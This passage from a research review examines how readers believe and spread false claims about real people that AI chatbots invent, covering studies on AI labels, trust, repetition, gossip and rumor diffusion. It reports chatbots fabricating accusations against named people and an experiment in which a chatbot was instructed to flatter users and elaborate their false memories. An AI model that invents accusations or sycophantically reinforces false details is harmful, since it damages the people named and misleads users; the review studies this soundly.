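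Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found an effect of similar size in a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Participants read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. Half of them saw a note at the end that ChatGPT had generated the article. The note lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1 percent of the scale's range, and did not change support for the policy. The penalty was smaller among people who had just read a short explanation of generative AI, although the researchers had expected it to be larger. They collected the data in mid-2024, when about half the sample had heard little or nothing about the technology, so the penalty may have shrunk since.

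Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message in favor of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference well within chance, and by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label. Ratings of accuracy did not differ significantly either. However, the label called the AI an expert, which may have offset some distrust, and the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages beforehand.

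Some experiments have found a clearer penalty for AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another, people who learned that an AI had written advice thought the source less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

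AI may even have an advantage over a news service on political subjects. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), participants judged headlines that came with a credibility rating from ChatGPT or from Ground News, a company that tracks how outlets across the political spectrum cover a story. Both ratings made headlines seem more accurate, and Ground News's had a slightly larger effect overall. But people discounted the Ground News rating when the headline went against their politics, while ChatGPT's rating raised belief about equally either way, probably because people see ChatGPT as neutral. If that also holds for claims about people, a reader who would dismiss an accusation against a politician in a hostile newspaper might take it more seriously from a chatbot.

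Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, looked at whether readers who recognize an AI's writing find it less credible. Each of 99 students at a Polish university read one dialogue, written by GPT-4, in which a user asked an AI assistant about exercise and mental health. A third read accurate advice, a third mild pseudoscience and a third wild pseudoscience. They rated the dialogue's credibility on a seven-point scale, then said who they thought had produced it. The average rating was 4.11 among the 62 percent who recognized that an AI was involved, 4.18 among those who thought both speakers were human, and 4.10 among those who were unsure. The content mattered much more, with accurate advice averaging 5.30 and the two kinds of pseudoscience 3.73 and 3.36.

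People who say that the source makes no difference often have this result in mind, but the sample was too small to show that. The penalty Wang and colleagues measured would be a quarter of a point on this scale. With about 61 readers in one group and 28 in another, only a gap of roughly two thirds of a point would have stood out from chance. The students also grouped themselves by their guesses, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The result is good evidence against a large penalty but little evidence for or against a small one.

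### Answers to one's own question

Frederick Riehl got the claim about Mark Walters from ChatGPT's answer to his own question, not from a labeled headline. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied a similar situation using seven logic puzzles, each with a wrong answer that seems obviously right. Of the 359 people in their first experiment, 238 could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong.

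The second figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The 121 participants without a chatbot solved only 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Participants with one solved 71.0 percent when it was accurate and 31.5 percent when it was faulty. The faulty chatbot therefore lowered the success rate by about 14 percentage points across all puzzles, including those where people never opened it. If it had no effect on those, it must have lowered the success rate by about 27 points on the puzzles where people did consult it.

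Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence to 77.0 percent, from 65.3 percent without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In a later experiment, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20 percent, according to Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*. People who ask a chatbot about a stranger rarely get that kind of feedback.

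In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its wrong answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people using a chatbot to look up information. Those who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

The label experiments and the puzzle experiments conflict less than they seem to. A label experiment measures how much less people believe a text when they know an AI wrote it, and a drop of a few percentage points leaves most of their belief intact. In the puzzle experiments, Shaw and Nave measured how often people adopted an AI's answer. They had no comparison group with a human adviser, so people might follow a confident but mistaken one just as often.

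The situation probably matters as well. Someone scrolling past a labeled headline loses nothing by doubting it, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question wants an answer, usually doesn't know it, and has already decided that the chatbot is worth asking. Shaw told Dolan that showing people an "AI-generated answer" in a hypothetical scenario is not the same as letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant. A direct test would show some people a false claim as labeled text and give others the same claim in reply to their own question. None of these researchers ran that test, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

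Confabulated claims reach people in both ways. Users of X who came across the image of Meta AI's text about Robby Starbuck saw it much as Altay and Gilardi's participants saw labeled headlines. An employer who types an applicant's name into a chatbot is closer to the people with the puzzles but, unlike them, doesn't start with everything needed to check the answer.

### What makes an answer convincing

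Some features of an answer make it more believable whether or not it is true. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reviews research in which people trusted answers more when they read smoothly and were well structured, regardless of accuracy. A confident tone led people to overestimate the model, and references increased trust even when they were fabricated or irrelevant. Trust typically fell when people looked up the references and found them to be wrong, but that protects only those who check, as Riehl did.

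Ryser and colleagues also surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and 82 percent already knew that models hallucinate. Among those who used chatbots, 49 percent said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a slight loss and 31 percent a significant loss. Some said they adjusted their trust to what was at stake. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, and they may be less careful in practice than they say.

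Specific detail probably makes a claim more convincing too, though none of these experiments isolated its effect. Arve Hjalmar Holmen's neighbors could confirm some of the details about him, but even a reader who can't confirm any might take the exact length of a prison sentence as a sign that a court record exists.

An explanation can also persuade people to believe an AI's answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an AI's answer. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for correctly judging which ones were wrong. One group saw only the answers and judged 57.3 percent of them right. Another group, which also saw an argument for each answer, judged 66.0 percent right.

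The researchers conclude that such explanations persuade people regardless of whether the answer is correct, but their figures support this only weakly. The precision and recall they report imply that the supporting arguments raised acceptance of correct answers from 61 to 75 percent, but acceptance of wrong answers only from about 53 to 58 percent. Each group had 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so a difference of five points could easily be chance. The experiment does show that one-sided explanations gave no protection, since people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. A third group saw arguments both for and against each answer and accepted about 47 percent of the wrong ones.

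These participants knew enough science to follow an argument, and a bad derivation can contain a visible mistake. But an explanation of why someone was sued can be coherent, with a plausible motive and sequence of events, and still be entirely invented.

### Repetition

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of unfamiliar statements, some true and some false, and later rate the truth of each statement in a second list that mixes those statements with new ones. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, used this design with 567 people and tested them immediately and after a day, a week and a month. Participants rated repeated statements 4.52 for truth on average, compared with 4.14 for new ones, and the effect appeared at all four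 intervals.

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the statements seemed truer the more often people saw them. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process. Hassan and Barber explain that ease of processing and truth often go together in daily life, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth.

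The illusory truth effect is reliable but modest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, which covers 182 studies and 31,184 participants, puts it at a little over a third of a standard deviation after correcting for small-study effects. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* cites experiments that found it beyond trivia, in rumors, fake news and moral judgments. According to *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a review of the psychology of misinformation, seeing a false story just once can make people more likely to believe it later, even when fact-checkers have flagged it as disputed.

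A chatbot can easily repeat a claim during a conversation without adding evidence, as it did in Riehl's. A search page can do the same, as when Google's autocomplete and its AI Overview both mentioned a lawsuit against Wolf River Electric. Readers may mistake this repetition for confirmation, which would add to the effect of familiarity. An effect this small is unlikely to convince someone who firmly disbelieves an accusation, but it could matter to someone who is undecided, as most people are about a stranger.

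### False memories from chatbot conversations

A chatbot can also change what people remember. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One was about a security camera where the robbers had left their car, although they had arrived on foot.

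Some participants answered these questions on a form, some through a chatbot with a fixed script, and some through a chatbot that ran on a language model. The researchers had instructed the language-model chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When someone wrongly confirmed that there was a camera, it praised their attention to detail and added that the footage had probably captured the robbers' vehicle and possibly the robbers' faces. The table gives the share of the five false details that people remembered as real.

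| Group | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the written form, which suggests that the agreement and elaboration caused the false memories, rather than the chat format. People in the language-model group were also about twice as confident in their false memories as those who had answered no questions. Their false memories persisted for a week, but the gap between these two groups narrowed from 26 to 16 points because the group that had answered no questions made more mistakes than before.

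In a second experiment, reported in *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article on a subject such as drug development or shoplifting. Some then read a language model's summary of the article, and others discussed the article with a chatbot. For half of the people in each group, the model mixed false details with true ones. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were the most likely to remember false details as part of the original article.

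In *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, Hedrih (2026) reports that the misleading summary had a weaker effect, too small to rule out chance. This gives some support to the idea that conversation persuades people more than text on a page, although the researchers assigned people to the chatbot rather than letting them choose it. Hedrih also reports that people who talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident in their memories, unlike the participants in the robbery experiment. Each group had only 36 people, and the memory test came right after the conversation.

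Both teams made their chatbots mislead people on purpose, and both tested memory for a video or an article rather than belief about a person. The closest parallel would be someone who read an accurate report of how Brian Hood helped expose the bribery scandal, then discussed it with a chatbot that called him a culprit. That person might later remember the accusation as coming from the newspaper, in which case distrusting chatbots would not help them reject it.

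### Claims about strangers

A reader who distrusts a source may disbelieve its accusation but still think worse of the person accused. The main evidence comes from Baum and Abdel Rahman (2020), *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility*. Their 30 participants, mostly young women, saw web pages from eight well-known German news outlets. A separate group had rated four of these as highly credible, including Tagesschau, and four as not credible, including the tabloid Bild. Each page showed the outlet's logo, a stranger's face and a headline about something good, bad or neutral that the person had done. The researchers rotated the faces and headlines among the outlets so that no particular face or story could explain the results.

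Participants rated how likable each person was before and after seeing each page five times. Compared with neutral headlines, negative ones lowered likability by 1.52 points on a five-point scale, and positive ones raised it by 0.78 points. The outlet made no detectable difference.

In the main task, participants saw only the faces and judged how negative or positive each person was, based on what they had read. In the statistical model of these judgments, negative headlines had an effect of −8.35 when they came from trusted outlets and −8.06 when they came from distrusted ones. For positive headlines, the effects were 4.91 and 4.96. (These are units of the model, not points on the rating scale.) Yet participants rated the trusted outlets about three points higher on a five-point scale of trustworthiness.

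Baum and Abdel Rahman recorded brain activity to test their expectation that distrust takes effect at a later, more deliberate stage of thinking. A brain response that reflects careful evaluation, occurring about half a second after a face appears, was stronger for people who had been the subject of negative headlines, whether the outlet was trusted or distrusted. An earlier response, linked to emotional arousal, appeared for negative headlines only when they came from distrusted outlets. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is at most a hint that distrusted sources make bad news more emotionally arousing.

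The researchers suggest that participants may have remembered the headline but forgotten which outlet it came from, or remembered the outlet and ignored it. Their data cannot show which explanation is right. Either could explain why readers' impressions of a person are harder to protect than their beliefs about a claim. People naturally consider who made a claim when asked whether it is true, but when asked what someone is like, they think of what that person supposedly did.

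The participants reacted no less to headlines from outlets they distrusted, which suggests that caution does not explain the result. It can be sensible to avoid someone over an accusation that is only possibly true, but people weighing the odds in this way should react less when they distrust the source. In an earlier experiment that Baum and Abdel Rahman describe, words such as "allegedly" made similarly little difference to how people judged the person accused.

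The contrast with belief is still partly an inference, because Baum and Abdel Rahman never asked participants how likely each headline was to be true. Of the 29 people interviewed afterwards, 27 expressed no doubt that the reports were authentic. Someone can distrust Bild in general and still assume that a particular story has some basis. Timing may also matter, because people in the label experiments rated a headline's accuracy with the label in front of them, whereas here the logo had disappeared by the time they judged the faces. The study could also have missed a small effect of the outlet because it had only 30 participants, and none of the headlines came from an AI.

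## Which claims about people get passed on

A reader who half believes an invented accusation may forget it, act on it privately or tell someone else. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied what makes people pass things on, mostly through rumors about frightening events and gossip about acquaintances. None of the studies described here involved a claim invented by an AI, so applying their findings to such claims takes some inference.

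### Importance, ambiguity and anxiety

In 1946 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed a "basic law of rumor", which holds that the amount of rumor in circulation varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned, multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence about it. Because the two factors multiply, a rumor needs both. A stranger's supposed fraud conviction may be impossible to confirm, but people who don't care about the stranger have no reason to mention it.

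The law has a weaker basis than its name suggests. Allport and Postman adapted it from Douglas McGregor's 1938 work on how people make predictions rather than deriving it from observations of rumors. Later researchers found importance hard to measure, and the law leaves out emotion. It is still in use, however. Issues in Science and Technology's *Rumors Have Rules* sets out a framework for assessing rumors that keeps both factors and adds several more, including distrust of official information, novelty, emotional tone and position in a social network.

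The psychologist Ralph Rosnow later revised the theory. According to *Consumer Rumors and Corporate Communications*, his version has four factors: importance, uncertainty, personal anxiety and belief in the rumor. Rosnow thought that people repeat stories to explain things that worry them. They tend to choose stories they find credible, but pay less attention to plausibility when they are very anxious. Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia followed an online group's discussion of a rumor over six days, and they describe something similar in groups, whose members try to work out together what is going on.

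Pezzo and Beckstead, in *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission*, report that earlier researchers had generally found people more likely to pass on a rumor the more anxious it made them. Whether people believed the rumor had a less consistent effect. They add that these conclusions rested on relatively few studies, some of them tiny. Anthony (1973), in *Anxiety and Rumor*, introduced a rumor to only four groups of eight people. In another experiment, students waiting to retake an oral exam repeated rumors more eagerly if they had just watched a classmate fail it.

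In *Believing and sharing misinformation, fact-checks, and accurate information on social media*, Freiling, Krause and colleagues (2023) made some of their 719 American participants anxious and others relaxed, then showed them false, accurate and corrective claims about COVID-19. Anxiety increased participants' belief in all three types of claim and their willingness to share them. Anxious people therefore seem to pass on more claims in general, rather than falsehoods in particular.

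If the same holds for accusations, much depends on whether the reader feels threatened. Few people would repeat a story about a stranger in a distant country accused of murder, but parents on the accused person's street might repeat it within minutes, even if they doubted it. A person with no public profile, such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen, can still be important to a few hundred neighbors.

Confabulated claims fit the theory less well in one respect. Rumor researchers usually start with an uncertain situation and ask what people say about it. But nobody was wondering whether Mark Walters had embezzled money until ChatGPT wrote that he had. *How idle is idle talk?*, a review of a century of rumor research, argues that people discussing ordinary rumors also often create the ambiguity around them. On that view, an invented accusation is less unusual than it looks, because once someone has heard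 it, the lack of confirmation can become a topic of conversation.

### True and false stories on Twitter

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, measured how far stories traveled. They traced chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017 about stories that six fact-checking organizations had investigated. Each chain, or cascade, begins when someone posts the claim independently. The data contained about 126,000 cascades involving some 3 million people and, according to Science News, roughly 2,400 stories.

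True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people. The top 1 percent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000, which implies that nearly all false cascades stayed smaller. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Falsehoods were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted after the researchers accounted for the original poster's followers, activity and account age. Popular accounts did not explain the gap, because the people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers on average. Neither did automated accounts, which spread true and false stories about equally.

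Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that novelty was part of the reason. For about 5,000 users, they compared the rumors each person retweeted with a sample of the tweets that person could have seen in the previous 60 days. False rumors differed more from those earlier tweets than true rumors did. Replies to false rumors also contained more words expressing surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones contained more words expressing sadness, anticipation, joy and trust.

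One would expect surprise and disgust from people who have just read that a respected mayor went to prison for bribery. But the replies are only indirect evidence that moral outrage drives sharing, because the people who replied to a story were not necessarily those who retweeted it. The researchers also say they cannot claim that novelty causes retweets, and they sorted stories by topic, not by whether the stories accused anyone. But false political news spread furthest and fastest, reaching 20,000 people nearly three times as quickly as other false news reached 10,000, and much political news concerns the conduct of named people.

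Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalyzed the same data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*. Large cascades are usually also deeper and broader than small ones, so stories with larger cascades will differ in all three respects. When they compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in structure almost entirely disappeared. Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* gives the example of a false story and a true story that each reach 100 people. The two spread in much the same way, but false stories are more likely to reach 100 people.

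Juul and Ugander call this difference infectiousness. Juul's *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* describes simple models of contagion in which a single number sets infectiousness. Raising that number makes large cascades more common but does not change the shape of a cascade of any given size. A modest difference at each step can have a large effect on the total. If each person who sees a story passes it to an average of 0.5 new people, one post will reach two people on average, counting the person who wrote it. If the figure is 70 percent higher, at 0.85, the total is between six and seven.

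False stories still reached more people in the reanalysis, so the main finding holds. Vosoughi and colleagues also checked whether fact-checkers had picked unusual rumors. Three students independently judged 13,240 further cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and the pattern was nearly identical. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) likewise found that fake news spread through longer chains than true news on the Chinese platform Weibo.

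The main contrary evidence is an earlier analysis of about 4,000 rumors on Facebook, which found more shares per rumor for true ones. Vosoughi and colleagues acknowledge this analysis but discount it because the sample was smaller and ended before false news increased after 2013. That seems reasonable, but it leaves open how much the result depends on the platform. All of these samples also include only claims that somebody posted, so they miss falsehoods that people read and never mentioned, which is probably what happens to most chatbot errors.

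Sharing is also a poor measure of belief. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) argues that people share news for much the same social reasons they gossip. Some people who retweet a false story believe it, and others don't much care whether it is true. Someone might post a chatbot's absurd accusation because it is funny, or to embarrass the company that made the chatbot. People who see the post may take it more seriously than the person who shared it.

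### What people do with gossip

Most talk about people takes place in private, where researchers can't measure sharing by counting retweets. In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) studied this talk by texting 309 Dutch adults four times a day for ten days. Each message asked about the last time they had shared or heard information about someone who was absent. The researchers didn't use the word "gossip", to avoid putting people off. They collected 5,284 reports.

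Participants believed most of the gossip they heard. They gave it an average rating of 6.37 on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), and rated 63 percent of it as definitely true. They were slightly more doubtful when the teller's interests conflicted with those of the person being discussed. Hearing the same thing from more people made no detectable difference, and neither did the participants' own conflicts with that person. But the average was already so close to the top of the scale that there was little room for anything to raise it.

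This trust may have been well placed. Three quarters of the gossip came from someone's first-hand experience, and Dores Cruz and colleagues could not check whether any of it was accurate. Participants may also have left out gossip they thought was false. So the figure does not mean that people would believe a chatbot's invention at a similar rate if a friend told them it came from a chatbot. It is more worrying if the friend doesn't mention the chatbot, because the listener then judges the claim by how much they trust the friend, who is usually someone they know well and who has no wish to mislead them.

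Only 14.8 percent of the reports concerned someone breaking a social norm or rule. About 36 percent of the gossip was negative, 33 percent positive and 31 percent neutral, so people also pass on ordinary details, as long as they concern someone both people know. The norm violations usually involved someone the participants cared less about. On a 100-point scale, participants valued their relationships with these targets about 21 points less than their relationships with the targets of other gossip. Bad behavior may have caused some of that dislike. Dislike of a person was associated with what people talked about, but conflict with the person had no detectable effect on what they believed.

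Gossip was also linked to how people intended to behave. In 335 reports about acquaintances' trustworthiness, participants tended to value the relationship less than they had at the start of the study when the gossip portrayed the acquaintance as less trustworthy. When they valued the relationship less, they also tended to be less willing to help the person and more inclined to avoid them. The study could not establish cause, and it recorded intentions rather than actions. But it suggests that a false accusation might harm someone's relationships with people they know, even if no employer or customer hears of it.

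Some people have a reason to repeat an accusation whether or not they trust it. Samu and Takács (2021), in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, had 234 students in Budapest play repeated games in which each player could cooperate with a partner or exploit them. Between rounds, players could send each other a happy, neutral or sad face about a third player. Each player's earnings depended partly on how their reputation compared with those of five rivals. Players sent more negative gossip about rivals than about others, and recipients trusted gossip anyway.

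Some players could ask for a second opinion on the same person, and did so 68 percent of the time. This reduced negative gossip about rivals when reputation had little effect on earnings, but not when it had a large effect. The competitors who allegedly mentioned the supposed lawsuit against Wolf River Electric in sales talks also had an obvious use for the claim and little reason to check it.

Listeners make some allowance for such motives. In an experiment by Hess and Hagen (2006, *Psychological Adaptations for Assessing Gossip Veracity*), 151 German students imagined hearing from one colleague that another had been arrested for shoplifting. They rated their belief at 5.76 on a ten-point scale. When they learned that the two colleagues were competing for a promotion, the rating fell to 4.86. A chatbot is not competing with the person it describes, so a reader who relies on this cue will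 see no reason to doubt its claims. A rival who tells a customer to search for the company's name can also avoid suspicion, because the accusation then appears to come from Google.

### Loyalty, suspicion and blame

Research on political falsehoods and conspiracy theories applies to named people mainly because it deals with whom readers already distrust. In an experiment reported in *Emotions, Partisanship, and Misperceptions*, Weeks found that angry people judged uncorrected political misinformation more in line with their party. Anxiety sometimes made people's initial beliefs depend less on party and more on the information around them. Anger may therefore help a claim spread among people who already dislike its target, while anxiety may help it gain belief across party lines.

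Exposure is also uneven. *An Information Diffusion Approach to Rumor Propagation and Identification on Twitter* (2020) summarizes a study of fake news on Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election, in which seven sources accounted for more than half of all exposures. Political affinity and frequent tweeting about politics predicted who shared content from fake news sources. An invented claim about a politician or activist, unlike one about an accountant, can enter a network of people who are used to sharing such stories.

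Conspiracy stories have set off larger and longer-lasting cascades on social media than science stories. Vosoughi and colleagues point out that such comparisons don't show the effect of falsehood, since either type of story can be true or false and the two differ in style. It may matter more here that conspiracy theories, like many invented accusations, blame events on somebody's intentions. A claim of bribery or embezzlement gives people a deliberate act to condemn, which a wrong birthday does not.

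Hess and Hagen tested a related point using a story about an office party. Participants read that a colleague had seen a woman named Cathy making advances to the company president. Some also learned that Cathy was friendly and talkative, or that the president had talked to many people that night, which allowed a more innocent interpretation. Such details lowered belief from 5.09 to 4.71 on a nine-point scale. This effect was small, and it would probably be even weaker for a fabricated legal complaint, because a complaint is written to state what the defendant did and why it was wrong, and seldom includes facts that suggest an innocent explanation.

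A claim's plausibility is hard to separate from what readers already suspect about the person. A reader who thinks activists like Robby Starbuck are extremists may find the invented claim that he joined the Capitol riot likely and share it. One of his supporters may find it ridiculous and post it as proof that the AI is biased. Both spread the claim. A count of shares would therefore include people who didn't believe it and miss people who believed it but didn't share it.

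### Predictions and the cases on record

These findings suggest that people will pass on an invented accusation most readily if its target is well known and already disliked, or if it helps one of the target's rivals. A claim about a moral offense should spread further than an error about someone's career, particularly if it frightens people. Claims should also spread easily just after a dramatic event, when people badly want to know who was responsible and the facts are not yet known. Most errors about private people should go no further than the first reader, and a dull detail should interest only those who know the person.

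The table compares these predictions with six of the cases already described. It includes only retellings that someone has reported, and several of the accounts come from the person or company harmed.

| Target | Standing with likely readers | Reported retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Robby Starbuck (Meta's AI) | Controversial political activist | Someone posted the text on X |
| Dave Fanning | Well-known broadcaster | News sites published it, and people contacted him about it |
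| Wolf River Electric | Firm asking customers for large sums | Competitors raised it with customers, and Reddit users posted about it |
| Brian Hood | Local mayor | Members of the public told Hood |
| Mark Walters | Radio host known to gun-rights supporters | Riehl told his business partner and the supposed plaintiff |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | No public profile | None known before he complained |

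The cases fit the pattern, but they are a weak test of it, because claims that nobody repeated rarely come to light. The claim about Holmen did only because he looked himself up. His supposed offense was the worst of the six, which suggests that a shocking accusation is not enough to make a claim spread if no reader knows the person. An equally good explanation is that ChatGPT never gave anyone else that answer.

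In two of the cases, people repeated the claim to check it or to warn the target. Riehl's call to Alan Gottlieb ended the matter. Retelling a claim can therefore expose it as false, but the studies of Twitter count every retweet the same way, so they cannot distinguish retweets that expose a falsehood from those that spread it.

The prediction about breaking events is the hardest to judge from these cases. Walters comes closest to testing it, since Riehl asked about a lawsuit filed that same day, but the lawsuit probably interested few people. After a shooting, thousands of people may ask for the name of a gunman whom the police have not identified. Their question assumes that there is a name to give, and such questions often lead a model to supply an answer, as Jung and Gonen found with nonexistent events.

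Web search would not necessarily prevent this. In the hours after an attack, the available posts may mostly be guesses. A chatbot that repeats one is passing on a deliberate falsehood or an honest mistake rather than inventing a claim, but the result for the person named is much the same. The chatbot's answer may also make an anonymous guess look like a finding. Importance, ambiguity and anxiety would all be at their highest then, so readers would be unusually likely to pass the name on.

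### Harm without contagion

A traditional rumor has to spread to do much damage, but a model's false claim about someone does not depend on retelling, because the model can give the same answer to many people who have never been in contact. Each of them may privately decide not to hire, date or do business with the person the claim is about.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let N be the number of people who ask about someone, q the share of them who receive the false claim, and b the share of those who believe it. The number who believe it directly is then N × q × b. Let R be the average number of new believers that each believer creates by telling others. The direct believers create R times their own number, those people create R times theirs, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the series adds up to:

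total believers = Nqb / (1 − R)

Suppose 2,000 people ask, 5 percent receive the claim and 40 percent of those believe it. That makes 100 recipients and 40 direct believers. If R is 0.3, those 40 convince 12 others, who convince between three and four more, and so on, for a total of about 57 believers. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them for a real confabulated claim.

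In this example, 40 of the 57 believers got the claim directly from the model. A rumor with the same R that started with one believer would end with between one and two on average. It would need an R of about 0.98 to reach 57, close to the point where a rumor keeps growing until there are no new people left to convince. A chatbot can therefore lead dozens of people to believe an accusation that is too dull or obscure to spread as a rumor.

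The least certain number is probably q. The accusation against Walters did not recur when he and Riehl tried again the next day, which suggests that q is low, but several people told Hood about his supposed imprisonment, which suggests that it is higher. A model may be more likely to repeat a claim when an association influences its guess, as the bribery scandal probably did for Hood, than when it picks a detail more or less at random. AI summaries in search results may repeat claims even more often, because a company can show much the same text to everyone who enters the same words. If q were 90 percent instead of 5 percent, the total would rise from 57 to just over 1,000.

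The formula gives an average and leaves out several things. It holds R constant at every step, although the last people to hear a story may care less about the target than the first. It also omits people who don't believe the claim but repeat it anyway. If the 60 doubters in the example each convinced 0.1 other people on average, the total would be at least 66. Finally, it counts only believers in one particular claim, whereas people asking about Starbuck could have received different accusations. People who believe different false things about someone may all end up thinking worse of him.

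A claim can also become more convincing when people compare the separate answers they were given. In Hess and Hagen's story about the office party, belief rose from 4.81 when one colleague reported the incident to 6.97 when four did. In another version, participants heard about it from two people. Belief on a ten-point scale averaged 4.82 when the second person only repeated what the first had said, and 6.26 when each said she had seen it herself. Two managers who have each asked a chatbot about an applicant may treat the answers as independent accounts, although both came from the same model and the second is effectively a repetition.

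These were imagined scenarios, and Dores Cruz and colleagues found no sign that extra sources increased belief in everyday gossip. But relying on independent sources is sensible and usually works. In the Twitter data, true rumors were more likely than false ones to have more than 1,000 separate starting points. Many people can witness the same event or read the same accurate report, whereas a falsehood normally has to begin with someone making it up. A model that repeats an invented claim to everyone who asks gives it many separate starting points, as true stories tend to have.

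This also limits how much discouraging people from sharing can achieve. Johan Ugander told Stanford Engineering that policy should concentrate on making false news less infectious, and he pointed to experiments in which people shared less of it after being encouraged to consider its accuracy. In the example above, stopping every retelling would reduce the number of believers from 57 to 40, while halving the share of askers who receive the claim would reduce it to about 29.

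## How hedges and sources are lost in retelling

When people retell a claim, they usually shorten it, and they often leave out its original source and any hedges. Someone who hears only an accusation has less reason to doubt it than someone who knows that a chatbot wrote it with a hedge. Researchers have measured such losses in claims retold along chains of people and chains of AI models, though none of these studies used accusations against real people.

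### The friend of a friend

In 1969 a rumor spread in the French town of Orléans that Jewish shopkeepers were kidnapping young women from their fitting rooms. It was false, but people who repeated it often cited a source, such as a friend's father who was a policeman on the case. The sociologist Edgar Morin noticed that the chain of sources did not grow as the rumor traveled, because each new teller left out the person who had told them. The policeman was therefore always a friend's father.

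Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020) call this source shortening in *It happened to a friend of a friend*. They recruited 1,824 people online for four experiments on it. In the first, 501 participants imagined running into a friend who warned them of something alarming, such as a bear escaped from the zoo. The researchers varied the source the friend gave, and participants rated how sure they were that the story was true, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

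| Source the friend gave | Average rating |
|---|---|
| My father, who works at the zoo | 4.49 |
| A friend whose father works at the zoo | 4.11 |
| A friend | 3.43 |
| A friend of a friend whose father works at the zoo | 3.33 |
| A friend of a friend | 3.28 |

Participants found the story more believable when it came from an insider two steps away, such as a friend's father who worked at the zoo, than when it came from an unnamed friend. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations, and it disappeared when the chain had one more link. In a repeat with 299 new participants, the difference shrank to 0.24 standard deviations. That result alone could have been chance, but the difference was significant when the researchers pooled the two experiments. Participants rated the story most believable when it came from the speaker's own father, but people seldom cite such a source for a false rumor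 because the listener might know that the father doesn't work at the zoo.

In the other two experiments, participants read a rumor and typed a warning to their best friend, who then asked how they knew. In the larger one, with 694 participants, people whose rumor included an insider left that person out 36.5 percent of the time, while people whose rumor had no insider added one only 3.1 percent of the time. Among those who mentioned an insider, 70 percent placed that person two steps away, although many should have reported a longer chain. Among those who didn't, 74 percent gave a single link, such as "a friend told me". Participants were also more willing to share a rumor if it came with an insider and a short chain.

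These rates imply what would happen in a long chain if everyone behaved like the participants. Let c be the share of retellings that mention an insider. It stops changing when losses and additions balance:

0.365 × c = 0.031 × (1 − c)

This gives a c of about 0.08, so about one retelling in twelve or thirteen would still mention an insider. Altay and colleagues built a fuller model that also tracks the number of links. In that model, about 80 percent of people end up saying only that a friend told them.

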